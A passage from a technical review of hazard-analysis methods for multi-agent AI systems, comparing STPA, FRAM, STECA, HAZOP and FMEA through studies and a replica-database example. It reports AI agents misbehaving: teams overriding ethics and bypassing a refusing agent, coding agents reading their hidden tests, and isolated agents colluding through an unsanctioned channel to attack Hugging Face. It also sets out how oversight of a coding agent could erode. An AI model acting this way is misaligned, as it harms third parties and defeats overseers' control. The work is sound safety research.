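In one variation, an almost direct trial of component-level testing, each agent debugged its code against the tests for its own request. Two unaware agents then produced a working combination for 38% of the competing requests. A single agent with both requests and both sets of tests succeeded on 98%. Even with good tests for each part, most of the joint failures remained.

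Mediratta and colleagues also examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.8 by hand. When agents worked at the same time on competing requests, 58% of failures involved two pieces of code that each passed their own tests but did not work in any combination. Nearly all of these produced a merge conflict, a warning from the version-control software that two edits overlap. The replica pool has no such warning, so pairs that needed a common interface are a closer comparison. In 53% of their failures, the code merged without any conflict and then broke on a mismatched name, function signature or data format.

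The researchers conclude that a communication channel is not enough, since messages closed little of the gap. But when each agent could also read the other's request, success rose to 56%, close to the single agent's 62%. Much of the problem for this model therefore seems to have been that neither agent learned what the other had been asked to do. An analyst could see this missing feedback in a control structure without running either agent.

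Neither benchmark shows how often coding agents conflict in practice, because both research groups chose tasks likely to cause conflicts. ParallACT also excluded competing requests whose separate solutions could simply be merged.

### Teams that pursue business goals

Working together can also change what agents will do. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams using the same model. Ten were consulting projects based on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful, such as discriminatory lending. In one of the two software tasks, the agents wrote a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so saving money meant leaving some patients with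 sepsis untreated.

The teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly against the published principles used to train the model. In the consulting projects, single agents using Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams did, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more projects and a refusal earned a perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams found the same difference in a sample of 74.

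When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued among themselves. A component-level test would count that refusal as safe behaviour, but because the others worked around it, it had little effect on the team's final proposal. Agents with narrow assignments also tended to overlook ethical constraints on the project as a whole.

Shen and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving the single consultant a list of the team's roles and asking it to simulate the team's discussion, and by allowing the single programmer extra iterations. A team still differs from one agent in several ways, including its roles, messages and division of labour, so the size of the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. The researchers claim only that such gaps exist in realistic settings, not that every model has one.

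*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) gave teams of agents tasks where a safety goal and a business goal could not both be met. Having the agents check one another, through mutual review or a group chat, did not reliably return the teams to the behaviour of a single agent. A designer who adds a reviewing agent would therefore have to test the whole team again.

### Faults that component-level tests can find

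Many failures in groups of agents begin with one agent's mistake. In the ParallACT runs on competing requests, 42% of failures were not caused by combining the code. In each of these, at least one agent's code failed its own tests. Testing that agent alone could have exposed the problem with much less work.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic) on 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and general reasoning. The planner proposed an answer, the executor solved the problem after seeing that answer, and the critic could revise the result. Barrak recorded the answer at every stage and concluded that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. On the general-reasoning questions, that rate ranged from 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 40% for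 GPT-4o.

This supports testing the first agent in a chain carefully, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The "plan" was only a proposed answer, and Barrak attributed the error to the planner whenever all three stages were wrong, so questions too hard for every model counted against the planner. Later agents also repaired many early errors. With GPT-4o as planner, accuracy on general reasoning was 77% when GPT-4o also filled the other two roles, and 91% when Claude Sonnet and Gemini filled them.

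The study also shows how well tests of single models predicted the results of a chain. These figures are for chains in which one model filled all three roles and passed on its answers in a structured format:

| Questions | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o chain | Claude Sonnet alone | Claude Sonnet chain | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 43.7% | 77.2% | 58.2% | 89.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
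| Programming | 69.3% | 89.0% | 53.5% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Logic | 67.5% | 71.4% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 85.2% |

On general reasoning and logic, the models ranked the same alone and in a chain. On programming, Claude Sonnet was the weakest model alone, but its chain did much better than GPT-4o's. Component-level tests were therefore a useful but not completely reliable guide in this study.

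Barrak's agents worked in a fixed order, and none could change the question while another was answering it. The assumption behind testing each component alone is therefore much safer in such a chain than in the replica pool. Recording each stage's answer is useful in both, because it lets engineers find individual errors in a joint test.

### Test cases from a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis can shorten a joint test by naming the context in which a conflict would occur. Engineers then create that context deliberately instead of waiting for it. The STPA of the replica pool leads to these tests, among others:

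| Entry in the analysis | Context that the test creates | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-2, from stale feedback | The harness pauses the cost agent after it reads three, and the maintenance agent completes a removal | The cost agent's removal goes ahead |
| UCA-3, from overlapping removals | The first replica takes a minute to leave service, and the second agent starts during that minute | *n* falls to 1 |
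| UCA-3, from a wrong process model | An old message says that maintenance has finished, and a new notice says that a removal is under way | The cost agent requests a removal |
| Late command | The provider delays the cost agent's command until another removal has begun | The pool accepts the command |
| SC-2, on a quiet night | One replica is serving and load is low | No controller restores a second replica within the time limit |

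The first test should expose the original double removal within minutes, while a ten-hour test with random timing would miss it about 89% of the time. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting similar faults, such as delayed responses, corrupted results and unavailable sub-agents, where agents hand over work or use tools and memory. The hazard analysis helps engineers choose which faults to inject and what outcome to look for.

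A forced test measures how often the agents cause a hazard once the context exists, so engineers have to estimate separately, from schedules or logs, how often the context arises. If the agents start within five seconds of each other in 0.28% of hours, and 80% of forced runs end in a double removal, the company can expect about 19 double removals a year. Because a language model's responses vary, one run without a hazard is weak evidence of safety. Engineers would need 59 such runs in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate in that context is below 5%.

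Test results can also correct the analysis. Suppose the pool refuses a removal and the cost agent then shuts down the machine directly. The control structure lacked that command, so the analyst has to add it and repeat the later steps. The coding agents that read their hidden tests exposed a similar omission, since the researchers had not intended to give them that access. If the agents pass a forced test, the analyst still keeps the unsafe control action in the table, because a new model or prompt could bring the failure back.

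Some remedies that seem sensible make matters worse. For the ParallACT runs in which two agents worked in turn, an analyst might have recommended showing the second agent a history of the first one's edits. When Mediratta and colleagues tried this, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 30% of handovers, up from 15%. Judging from the transcripts, the second agent often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at the request it had been given. The extra feedback left it with a wrong process model, which an analyst could now add to the table as a loss scenario.

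Tests derived only from the analysis would miss any hazard the analyst overlooked. If the analyst had left out the nightly reporting agent, for example, no test would run large queries during a repair. Some joint tests therefore have to run without a script, with every program that normally uses the database switched on, and for long enough to include the nightly jobs.

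## Hazard analyses of language-model agents so far

Tests built from a hazard analysis miss the same hazards the analysis misses, so it matters how complete these analyses are for language-model agents. The most detailed one described here covers a coding agent inside a company that develops frontier models, the most capable AI models available, and deals mainly with how people oversee that one agent. Reports that list the ways groups of agents fail cover conflict between agents more fully, but they do not analyse a particular design.

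### A coding agent and its overseers

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA, FRAM and a third method, STECA, to a coding agent that a frontier AI company uses internally. Such an agent can change the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and evaluate the agent itself. The researchers studied loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

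The company in the study is a composite that the researchers reconstructed from regulations, research, and published documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They assumed it already had safeguards, including automated monitoring, restricted environments for some agents, and human review before code enters the shared codebase. They then looked for what could still go wrong.

### STECA and gaps in a written plan

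Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming introduced in a 2015 MIT thesis, is a method for finding gaps in a concept of operations, the written description of how a system should operate. Engineers can write this description long before a detailed design exists. The analyst turns the text into control loops and checks whether each loop is complete, whether controllers have the responsibilities that safety requires, and whether the controllers coordinate.

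A concept of operations for the replica database might read: "The cost agent may take replicas out of service to save money. The maintenance agent may take them out for repair. At least two replicas must be serving at all times. Pausing the agents is possible if service is at risk." STECA would expose these gaps:

| Check | Gap in the text | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete control loops | No mention of who may pause the agents, or what information would prompt a pause | Nobody intervenes at night |
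| Safety responsibilities | No controller is responsible for keeping two replicas in service | One replica serves alone after a double removal |
| Coordination | Two agents may remove replicas, with no rule about doing so at the same time | The double removal itself |

The analyst can find all three gaps without knowing how either agent works. But the text leaves out the nightly reporting agent, and STECA is little help with a controller that isn't in any document.

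AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents. Their model has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and yielded about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Three patterns dominated:

- Four actions had no named controller. These were maintaining the rules on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator.
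- The documents described mechanisms that enforce rules, such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but did not identify who writes and updates those rules. Reviewers check changes one at a time, so many small relaxations could add up without anyone examining the total.
- A senior safety officer could authorise temporary deployment before an audit was complete, but no named controller had the matching power to scale deployment back.

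The third pattern may be narrower than it sounds. According to the study's table of control relationships, the safety officer can also restrict the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling. The gap seems to be that no named person can pull back a model already in use.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have a control that its public documents don't mention. They designed a second pass to compare the requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, and to mark each requirement as supported, violated or unknown. They do not report how many fell into each group. The most useful result for an outsider is therefore a list of questions to ask the company.

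### STPA of the coding agent

The STPA uses a much simpler diagram with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent, which acts on the codebase. The researchers derived eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions from this diagram. A language model helped them generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they condensed into 35 general types.

In one of the unsafe control actions, the safety team stops the agent only after the agent has produced harmful output. The team may have noticed the problem but needed approval to act, or the warning may have arrived late. According to public documents, human review came about 30 minutes after an interaction ended. An agent that acts every 20 seconds, like those in the replica example, could take 90 actions in that time. The double removal is over within half a minute, so a reviewer could help restore a replica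 but not prevent the hazard.

Several scenarios involve more than one controller. The engineer and the safety team can both stop the agent, and each may assume the other will. Processes the agent started may keep running after someone stops it. A stopped agent may also leave a lock on a shared resource, which could block other agents in much the same way as the deadlock over replicas. But the diagram has only one coding agent, so the analysis doesn't cover what happens when two copies of the agent change the same code.

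The list of hazards may have contributed to this omission. Carlucci and colleagues link stopping a normally working agent to two hazards: safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities, and a task beyond what the company has validated. Stopping the agent seems unlikely to cause either. As with UCA-1, a hazard may be missing from the list. The scenario with the abandoned lock suggests a candidate, "the codebase or infrastructure is in an inconsistent state". Clashing changes by two agents would lead to the same hazard, so adding it to the list might have prompted the analysts to look for such changes.

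### FRAM and the slow loss of safeguards

For the FRAM analysis, the researchers assumed that the controls worked as designed and asked whether ordinary variation could still cause a loss of control. They modelled four activities: a developer using the agent, the agent writing code, reviewers accepting code, and monitoring. Two background functions supplied infrastructure and policies. They identified four patterns:

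| Pattern | How it develops |
|---|---|
| Safeguards loosen together | Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never fire and keep the same review rules while the volume of code grows |
| The model changes overnight | A new model arrives, but monitoring is still adjusted to the old one |
| Agent-written code fills the codebase | The agent's habits become part of the tests and examples used to judge its later work |
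| Explanations influence reviewers | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code and checks whether the two agree, instead of judging the code independently |

A calculation shows why the first pattern matters. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of problems, so one problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If people then loosen each safeguard until it misses 20%, through adjustments that might each look reasonable to the person making them, eight in 1,000 get through. If the safeguards also come to miss the same problems, 200 in 1,000 get through.

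The third pattern is an indirect coupling between agents. One run adds code and a later run reads it as an example to follow, so mistakes spread between runs through the codebase, much as they spread through shared records in the AI Village.

Carlucci and colleagues had to adapt FRAM because it normally assumes that technology varies little. They worked from documents describing how work should be done, although FRAM relies on observing how people actually do it. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it would fit poorly if an agent were deliberately avoiding its monitors. The researchers discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

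None of the three analyses was checked against operational data, so the findings are hypotheses about a composite company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to rank the findings by likelihood or severity. They specify data a company could use to check for drift, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

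### Causes of error in a single agent

Other researchers have written general prompts that an analyst can apply to many systems. In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues published a framework that covers each part of a control loop: the control algorithm, the process model, the controlled process, and the actuators, sensors and delays. For each part, they suggest how characteristics of AI could contribute to a loss of control. They demonstrate the framework on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

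For the cost agent, the prompt about delays could help an analyst find the command waiting in the cloud provider's queue. The framework leaves multi-agent systems to later work and does not yet fully cover systems with no single controller. It also does not address whether a model's goals are acceptable or whether anyone should deploy the model, because it is meant to organise thinking about control once a system exists.

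Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, a position paper from a conference on multi-agent systems, start from human error. Safety specialists use a list of 12 common causes known as the "dirty dozen", and the paper proposes a counterpart for each in AI agents. Four of them fit the replica example:

| Cause in people | Counterpart in an agent | Replica example |
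|---|---|---|
| Lack of communication | It does not receive adequate information about the system | The cost agent gets no notice of the maintenance agent's removal |
| Lack of teamwork | Its role is poorly integrated with those of other agents | The two agents have no way to reserve the spare replica |
| Stress | Conditions change faster than the model can respond | The count changes during the 20 seconds before a removal |
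| Fatigue | It needs more context than the model can process | The cost agent loses track of an earlier notice |

Bellay and colleagues argue that engineers should treat agents' errors the way safety specialists treat human errors, by accepting that some will happen and designing the system to contain them. Retraining the model is only one possible response. In one of their examples, a tool labelled "deliver pizza" fires a cannon. An agent that reasons perfectly from the label would still cause harm, so the remedy has to include fixing the tool.

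This supports constraints such as DC-1, which stops an unsafe removal whatever the agents decide. The paper also proposes a critic agent that watches for individually harmless steps that become dangerous together. In the double removal, a critic that checked only the cost agent's plan would approve it, so the critic would need to see both agents' plans and their timing. The paper lists STAMP and STPA among its keywords, but it doesn't carry out a hazard analysis or test any of its proposals.

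Two STPA analyses from 2026, Doshi and colleagues' study of the calendar agent and *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, also centre on a single language model. Both include several controllers, but neither is about two AI agents competing for control of the same resource.

### The Gradient Institute's toolkit

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their 2025 toolkit for organisations that control all of their agents. In their example, personnel, IT and finance agents must coordinate records, computer access and pay for a new employee's first day. The toolkit describes four typical arrangements, including a central agent that delegates to specialists and a "swarm" of agents that work on one problem together. An organisation can find the arrangement closest to its own and see which of the six failure modes are most relevant.

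The toolkit then suggests studying those failures through simulation, observational data, comparison with a baseline, capability benchmarks, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Reid and colleagues put most weight on validity, which includes whether an assessment measures what it claims to and agrees with real outcomes. They doubt that any one method is valid enough alone, so they recommend combining several and exposing the system to real consequences in stages. The replica company might begin with a simulated pool, then let the agents propose removals on the live database without carrying them out, and finally allow real removals while an engineer watches.

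This work addresses interaction between agents more directly than the analyses of the coding agent do. One of its failure modes, in which individually sensible goals produce a poor result for the group, describes the loop between the cost and scaling agents. But an analyst using the toolkit starts from general failure modes, not from the commands in a particular design. The toolkit can help a company decide how to study a conflict between two agents, while STPA is better suited to finding which commands conflict. The toolkit also focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones, and it leaves each organisation to judge severity.

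### When no one can see the whole system

STPA requires a control structure, and drawing one is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. To see how this affects the replica example, suppose the company rents its machines from a cloud provider whose own agent shuts down faulty ones:

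| Tier | Meaning | Who can draw the control structure | Replica example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | The company draws its three agents and its operator |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Each draws its own part, and they or a shared platform must join the parts | The provider's agent appears only in the provider's diagram |
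| Open environments | No common authority binds the agents | Nobody can draw all of it | Customers' agents, unknown to the company, send queries to the database |

Under federated governance, the cost agent might remove one replica just as the provider's agent shuts down the machine that runs another. Each organisation's diagram could be correct and still not show the conflict. DC-2 requires every removal to go through one check, but the company cannot impose this rule on the provider unless their contract allows it.

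The company and the provider could exchange the command tables needed for Placke's comparison without revealing their models or prompts. Reid and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which 13 banks worked together on fraud detection in a 2025 trial, sharing patterns instead of customer data. The company and the provider would also have to define their terms the same way. If the provider counts a replica as "serving" while it finishes its last requests and the company does not, their tables could match without showing an overlapping removal.

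STECA might work well here because it starts from documents. An analyst could search the contract for actions with no named controller, such as cancelling a shutdown. Joint testing could then show how the agents behave together. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared test environment. If that isn't possible, they suggest testing against simulated versions of the other party's agents, which is less reliable because the company has to guess how those agents work.

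Mistakes between organisations can also be harder to reverse. In an invented example from the report, a purchasing agent checks its $20,000 spending limit at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. The buyer then cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent never checks again and agrees to a price above the new limit, which is another error caused by a stale reading. To undo the deal, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, whereas the replica company can put a machine back into service on its own authority.

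In an open environment, the analyst can make the same worst-case assumption about unknown agents as in the proof for DC-1, and rely on limits the company controls, such as a cap on each customer's queries. A company may be operating in an open environment without realising it, because customers' agents may already be using a service built for humans.

The tiers help identify who can act, but they are a poor checklist for a company that looks only at its own tier. Reid and colleagues divide failures between agents under singular governance into two groups, misunderstandings at handoffs and errors that spread from agent to agent, and the double removal fits neither. They put failures over shared resources under federated governance, even though the report's first example is a single organisation whose agents use up a common daily allowance of calls to a service. The report allows a team or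 division to count as an "organisation", so a company whose cost and maintenance teams run separate agents could also consult the federated tier.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

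The agents did not issue opposing commands, but their joint actions produced a hazard, so this was a conflict point in the sense used for the replica pool. A control structure based on the intended design would have shown no path between the agents. The incident is therefore a good test of whether analysts had considered paths that were not supposed to exist. Four of the publications described above came out before it:

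| Work | Published | Treatment of several agents | Check against events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellay and colleagues | May 2025 | Poor communication and teamwork as causes of error | None |
| Reid and colleagues | July 2025 | Main subject, for agents under one organisation | Methods for gathering evidence, not a prediction about one system |
| Barrett and colleagues | December 2025 | Left mainly to later work | Demonstration on one example |
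| Carlucci and colleagues | June 2026 | One coding agent in the STPA, with related risks in the background material | None |

Carlucci and colleagues' concept of operations mentions this kind of interaction. It lists, among the risks that companies already recognised, models discovering unmonitored channels and copies of an agent communicating to get around the restrictions on each copy. It also describes research systems in which parallel agents share code and findings by design. But none of the eight hazards, 22 unsafe control actions, 35 types of loss scenario or four FRAM patterns deals with communication between separate runs. The closest cover processes that outlive the agent that started them and agent-written code that gradually influences later runs. The paper prints only the main patterns from its roughly 50 STECA findings, so an unprinted finding may have covered the subject.

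This omission could look worse in hindsight than it was. The background material also names many other risks, and nobody reading it in June knew which would matter in July. The researchers kept their models deliberately simple and described the results as exploratory. They were also studying a coding agent in everyday use, not a large cybersecurity evaluation.

Hindsight can also make an analysis look better than it was. The study lists as a hazard that agents act faster than people can detect and intervene. Someone could match that to the Hugging Face attack, but it would fit many other incidents equally well. An entry would count as a prediction of this conflict only if it described the possibility of supposedly separate agents communicating and acting together.

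Analysts can look for such interactions without knowing about any particular incident. Drawing 1,200 agents would be impractical, since they form 719,400 pairs, but analysts can draw two copies of the same agent and ask what one can send to the other. They can then add a third box for all the remaining copies and ask what a large group could do. Drawing a second copy also helps with the replica pool. If the company starts a second copy of the maintenance agent and forgets to switch off the first, the two can cause a double removal, which a diagram with one maintenance agent would not show.

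The incident is also hard to classify under the Gradient Institute's tiers. All the agents were OpenAI's, which suggests singular governance, but the attack reached a company outside that arrangement. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a more open tier by choosing to operate there. They also describe agents that leave the governed environment at runtime, although in their account an outside party induces them to leave. An analyst who assigns a system to a tier should therefore consider what would happen if its agents left that tier.

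None of these analyses predicted a specific conflict between agents that investigators later observed. This is weak evidence about whether the methods can do so, because most of the records needed to check belong to the companies that run the agents. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summary figures and give a designated auditor confidential access to the full operational data. If a company also gave the auditor a dated list of hazards before deployment, the auditor could compare it with later incidents and near misses, and nobody could change the list afterwards.

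## How much hazard analysis finds, and at what cost

Comparing a list of hazards with incidents that happen after the list's recorded date could take years. Researchers have more often applied two or more methods to the same design and compared the results.

Leveson makes the strongest claim from such comparisons in the introduction to her handbook with Thomas. She writes that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and other traditional methods, analysts using STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods had produced and many more, with much less time and fewer resources. She adds that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing about it, and only those using STPA found its cause.

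A reader cannot check this claim from the handbook, which names none of the evaluations because, as its preface explains, it is meant as practical instruction and omits references. A footnote mentions only that some of them were presented at past MIT workshops. The passage does not say who ran the cases with undisclosed accidents, what the accidents were, or how many attempts failed. These cases could be the best evidence in the field, because an analyst who does not know about an accident cannot work backwards from it, as Thomas could with the Mars Polar Lander. But without the number of attempts, a reader cannot tell how often the analysis succeeds.

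Some published comparisons favour STPA, but its developers took part in them. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes one that Leveson led in 2014. It compared STPA with the aerospace industry's recommended safety assessment process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. The STPA analysis included hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly those involving software, people and operations. Several other groups have since made their own comparisons.

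### Students in Stuttgart

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no controlled experiment that compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA, so they ran one at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students, most with little experience of safety analysis, into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. For each method, a group had two hours of training and up to two hours to agree on a list of software safety requirements.

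| Method | Mean share of all requirements reported | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The groups produced significantly more with STPA than with FMEA (*p* = 0.021) or fault trees (*p* = 0.001), and took significantly longer. Rotating the methods among the groups made it less likely that one strong group would decide the outcome, but each method's figures come from only three group results.

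The researchers call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of all correct answers that someone finds. Nobody knew the full list of requirements here, so the researchers divided by the total that all the groups reported. The three means add up to 100%, which can happen only if no two groups reported the same requirement for a system or if the researchers counted repeated requirements separately. The column therefore shows how much the groups reported with each method, and is only weak evidence of how much of the danger they found.

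STPA took longer, but its share per minute was still the highest, at about 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for FMEA and 0.26 for fault trees. The STPA groups used nearly all of the 120 minutes available, so they might have written more requirements with more time. For beginners, the experiment supports the handbook's claim that STPA yields more, but not its claim that STPA costs much less. The paper does not report how many of the requirements concerned conflicts between controllers.

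### Collision avoidance in Lund

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies both methods to a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Its three controllers assess the risk of a collision, apply the brakes and reduce the engine's torque. Sulaman, a researcher at Lund University, first analysed the system with STPA. Beer, a consultant with 20 years of industry experience, then applied FMEA without seeing Sulaman's results.

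The STPA contained 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. After matching equivalent entries, the researchers counted 30 distinct hazards, eight of which appeared only in the FMEA. This contradicts the handbook's statement that STPA has always covered everything the older methods found. However, each method had only one analyst, so the difference may come from the analysts, and STPA could still be capable of revealing the other eight. The STPA gave more detailed causes, such as signals that arrive late, while the FMEA also ranked the hazards by risk. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complemented each other.

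They also classified the hazards, and none of those that appeared only in the FMEA involved an interaction between components. Their percentages work out to five interaction hazards in total. Three were in both analyses and two were only in the STPA, a small difference in STPA's favour.

The advantage also depends on which hazards are classified as interactions. Two of the hazards that only Beer recorded were failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, one in each direction. He gave each a risk priority number of 80 out of 125. The driver and the automation share the brakes, so a failed handover can leave both or neither in control, as can happen when the operator takes over from the scaling agent in the replica example. If these two hazards also counted as interactions, each method would have found five of seven.

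### Emergency braking, container carriers and functional hazard analysis

Many comparisons of hazard analysis methods assess usability without measuring how many real hazards each method reveals. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2022) applied all four to automatic emergency braking. They used a framework for studying whether people will accept a technology to judge how well each method suits autonomous vehicles, and they discussed combining the methods. The results could help a company choose a method that its engineers will use, but they are weaker evidence about which method would expose a conflict.

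A study at VTT, a Finnish research centre, comes closer to a multi-agent system. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) examined a fleet of driverless carriers that share roads with trucks, manually driven machines and pedestrians. One program plans the terminal's work, another directs the carriers, and a third controls who may enter the area. Three researchers analysed this design with STPA, and two others used HAZOP.

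The two teams found mostly similar scenarios. Many of the dangers came from late or out-of-order commands, and both methods prompt the analyst to consider timing. The teams had agreed on the system description and exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more alike. Heikkilä and colleagues relied on the participants' experience and did not publish a count of scenarios.

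They see an important limit in HAZOP, which looks for deviations from the intended design and so gives little help when the intended behaviour is itself dangerous. In the replica example, if the design allows an agent 20 seconds to act, a count that is 20 seconds old is not late, so a HAZOP team might overlook the double removal. An analyst using STPA asks whether the removal is hazardous in that context, whatever the design allows.

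Heikkilä and colleagues say that the STPA and HAZOP analyses took a similar time. If they mean elapsed time, STPA used about 50% more person-hours, because it had three analysts and HAZOP had two. They also found that STPA required a much deeper understanding of the method. They point out that the handbook gives no direct references for its claims, and they do not conclude that either method can replace the other.

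In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which starts from failures of a system's functions. They examined each method's process, its treatment of effects that arise from interaction, and the requirements it produces. They concluded that STPA was the better choice for systems made of several interacting, software-intensive parts. Johnson had reached a similar view of STPA-Coordination, but he was testing his own method.

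### Why counts mislead

Different methods count items of different sizes, so their totals are not directly comparable. Hansen (2018), in *SafeT-Next Generation Safety Assessment Framework for Railway*, ran an STPA workshop on a new way of securing work areas on Norwegian railway tracks. The workshop produced 44 unsafe control actions, while earlier analyses of the same project had produced four hazards with HAZOP and eight failure modes with FMEA. STPA's count was 11 times HAZOP's.

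Hansen calculated that the four HAZOP hazards were equivalent to nine of the unsafe control actions, and the eight failure modes to 14. By that count, STPA found about five times as many as HAZOP. The gap narrows further if only unsolved problems count, because just eight of the 44 unsafe control actions remained after Hansen took existing safety barriers into account. The methods also differed in scope, since the HAZOP covered the whole system while the STPA concentrated on one function.

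The text of the Lund study reports 13 hazards common to STPA and FMEA and nine unique to STPA, but its table of matches shows 11 STPA hazards matched and 11 unmatched. The counts differ because two of the STPA entries each correspond to two FMEA entries, so the overlap is 11 STPA entries or 13 FMEA entries.

The replica example has the same problem. One analyst could record the double removal as a single conflict. Another could write UCA-2 (removal when two or fewer are serving) and UCA-3 (removal while another is under way) for each of the two agents, which makes four entries. Three loss scenarios for each entry would make 12 scenarios. The longer list might help an engineer design tests, but it would still describe the same conflict.

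A second difficulty is that nobody knows the full list of hazards in a real system. If one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20, both may have missed most of them, and the extra ten may be trivial or impossible. Judging an analysis by the number of hazards it finds encourages analysts to include trivial or impossible ones.

Analysts' results differ even when they use the same method. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, summarises experiments in which Suokas compared the results of several teams and methods with accident records. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. In another, the analysts missed more than 40% of the hazards in one part of the system. A study with one analyst per method, like the one in Lund, cannot separate differences between analysts from the effect of the method.

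### Estimating what two teams missed

Caseley and colleagues adapt a technique that biologists use to estimate animal populations. A biologist catches some animals, tags them and releases them. The share of tagged animals in a later catch indicates what share of the population was caught the first time. Similarly, the share of one team's hazards that another team had also listed indicates what share of all the hazards that other team found.

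Suppose that team A finds 20 hazards in a design, team B finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. Team A found ten of team B's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards, its 20 imply a total of 30. The general formula is

*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂ = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *N*₁₂ is the number of hazards on both. The teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards between them, so about five remain.

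The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Conflicts between controllers are likely to break the second assumption, because an analyst can find a crashed replica by looking at one part, but has to consider two agents and their timing to find the double removal. Suppose that a design really has 50 hazards, 20 of them easy to find and 30 hard:

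| Hazards | Number | Chance that a given team finds each one | Expected on each list | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 80% | 16 | 12.8 |
| Hard | 30 | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 50 | | 19 | 13.1 |

The formula then gives 19 × 19 / 13.1, or about 28 hazards. The teams have found about 25, so they would believe they had found roughly 90% of the hazards when they had found only half. The overlap is large mainly because both teams found the easy hazards.

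Both teams may miss the same hazards. If each team draws the three agents as a single box labelled "automation", neither will find the double removal. The estimate would be the same whether the design had one such conflict or 20. More teams would not help if they all used the same diagram.

The estimate can also be too high. If the two teams in the first example had worded two of their common hazards so differently that nobody matched them, the overlap would fall to eight and the estimated total would rise to 37.5. For the Lund lists of 22 and 21 hazards, the estimate is about 36 with an overlap of 13, but 42 with an overlap of 11. The estimate can also be too high when methods look for different kinds of hazard, because their lists overlap little even if each method has found nearly all of its own kind.

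An analyst could apply the formula to conflict points alone, so that the easy hazards don't dominate, but the counts would be very small. If each team found two conflicts and one was the same, the estimate would be four. If both were the same, it would be two, and with no overlap the formula would give no answer.

### Two contractors and four measures

Caseley, Guerra and Froome tried the technique on a British defence project. Two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a vehicle, and each kept its own list of hazards for its own design. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, using HAZOP, checklists and past experience. An independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the assessment, and a different auditor compared them at the end without seeing the earlier results:

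| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
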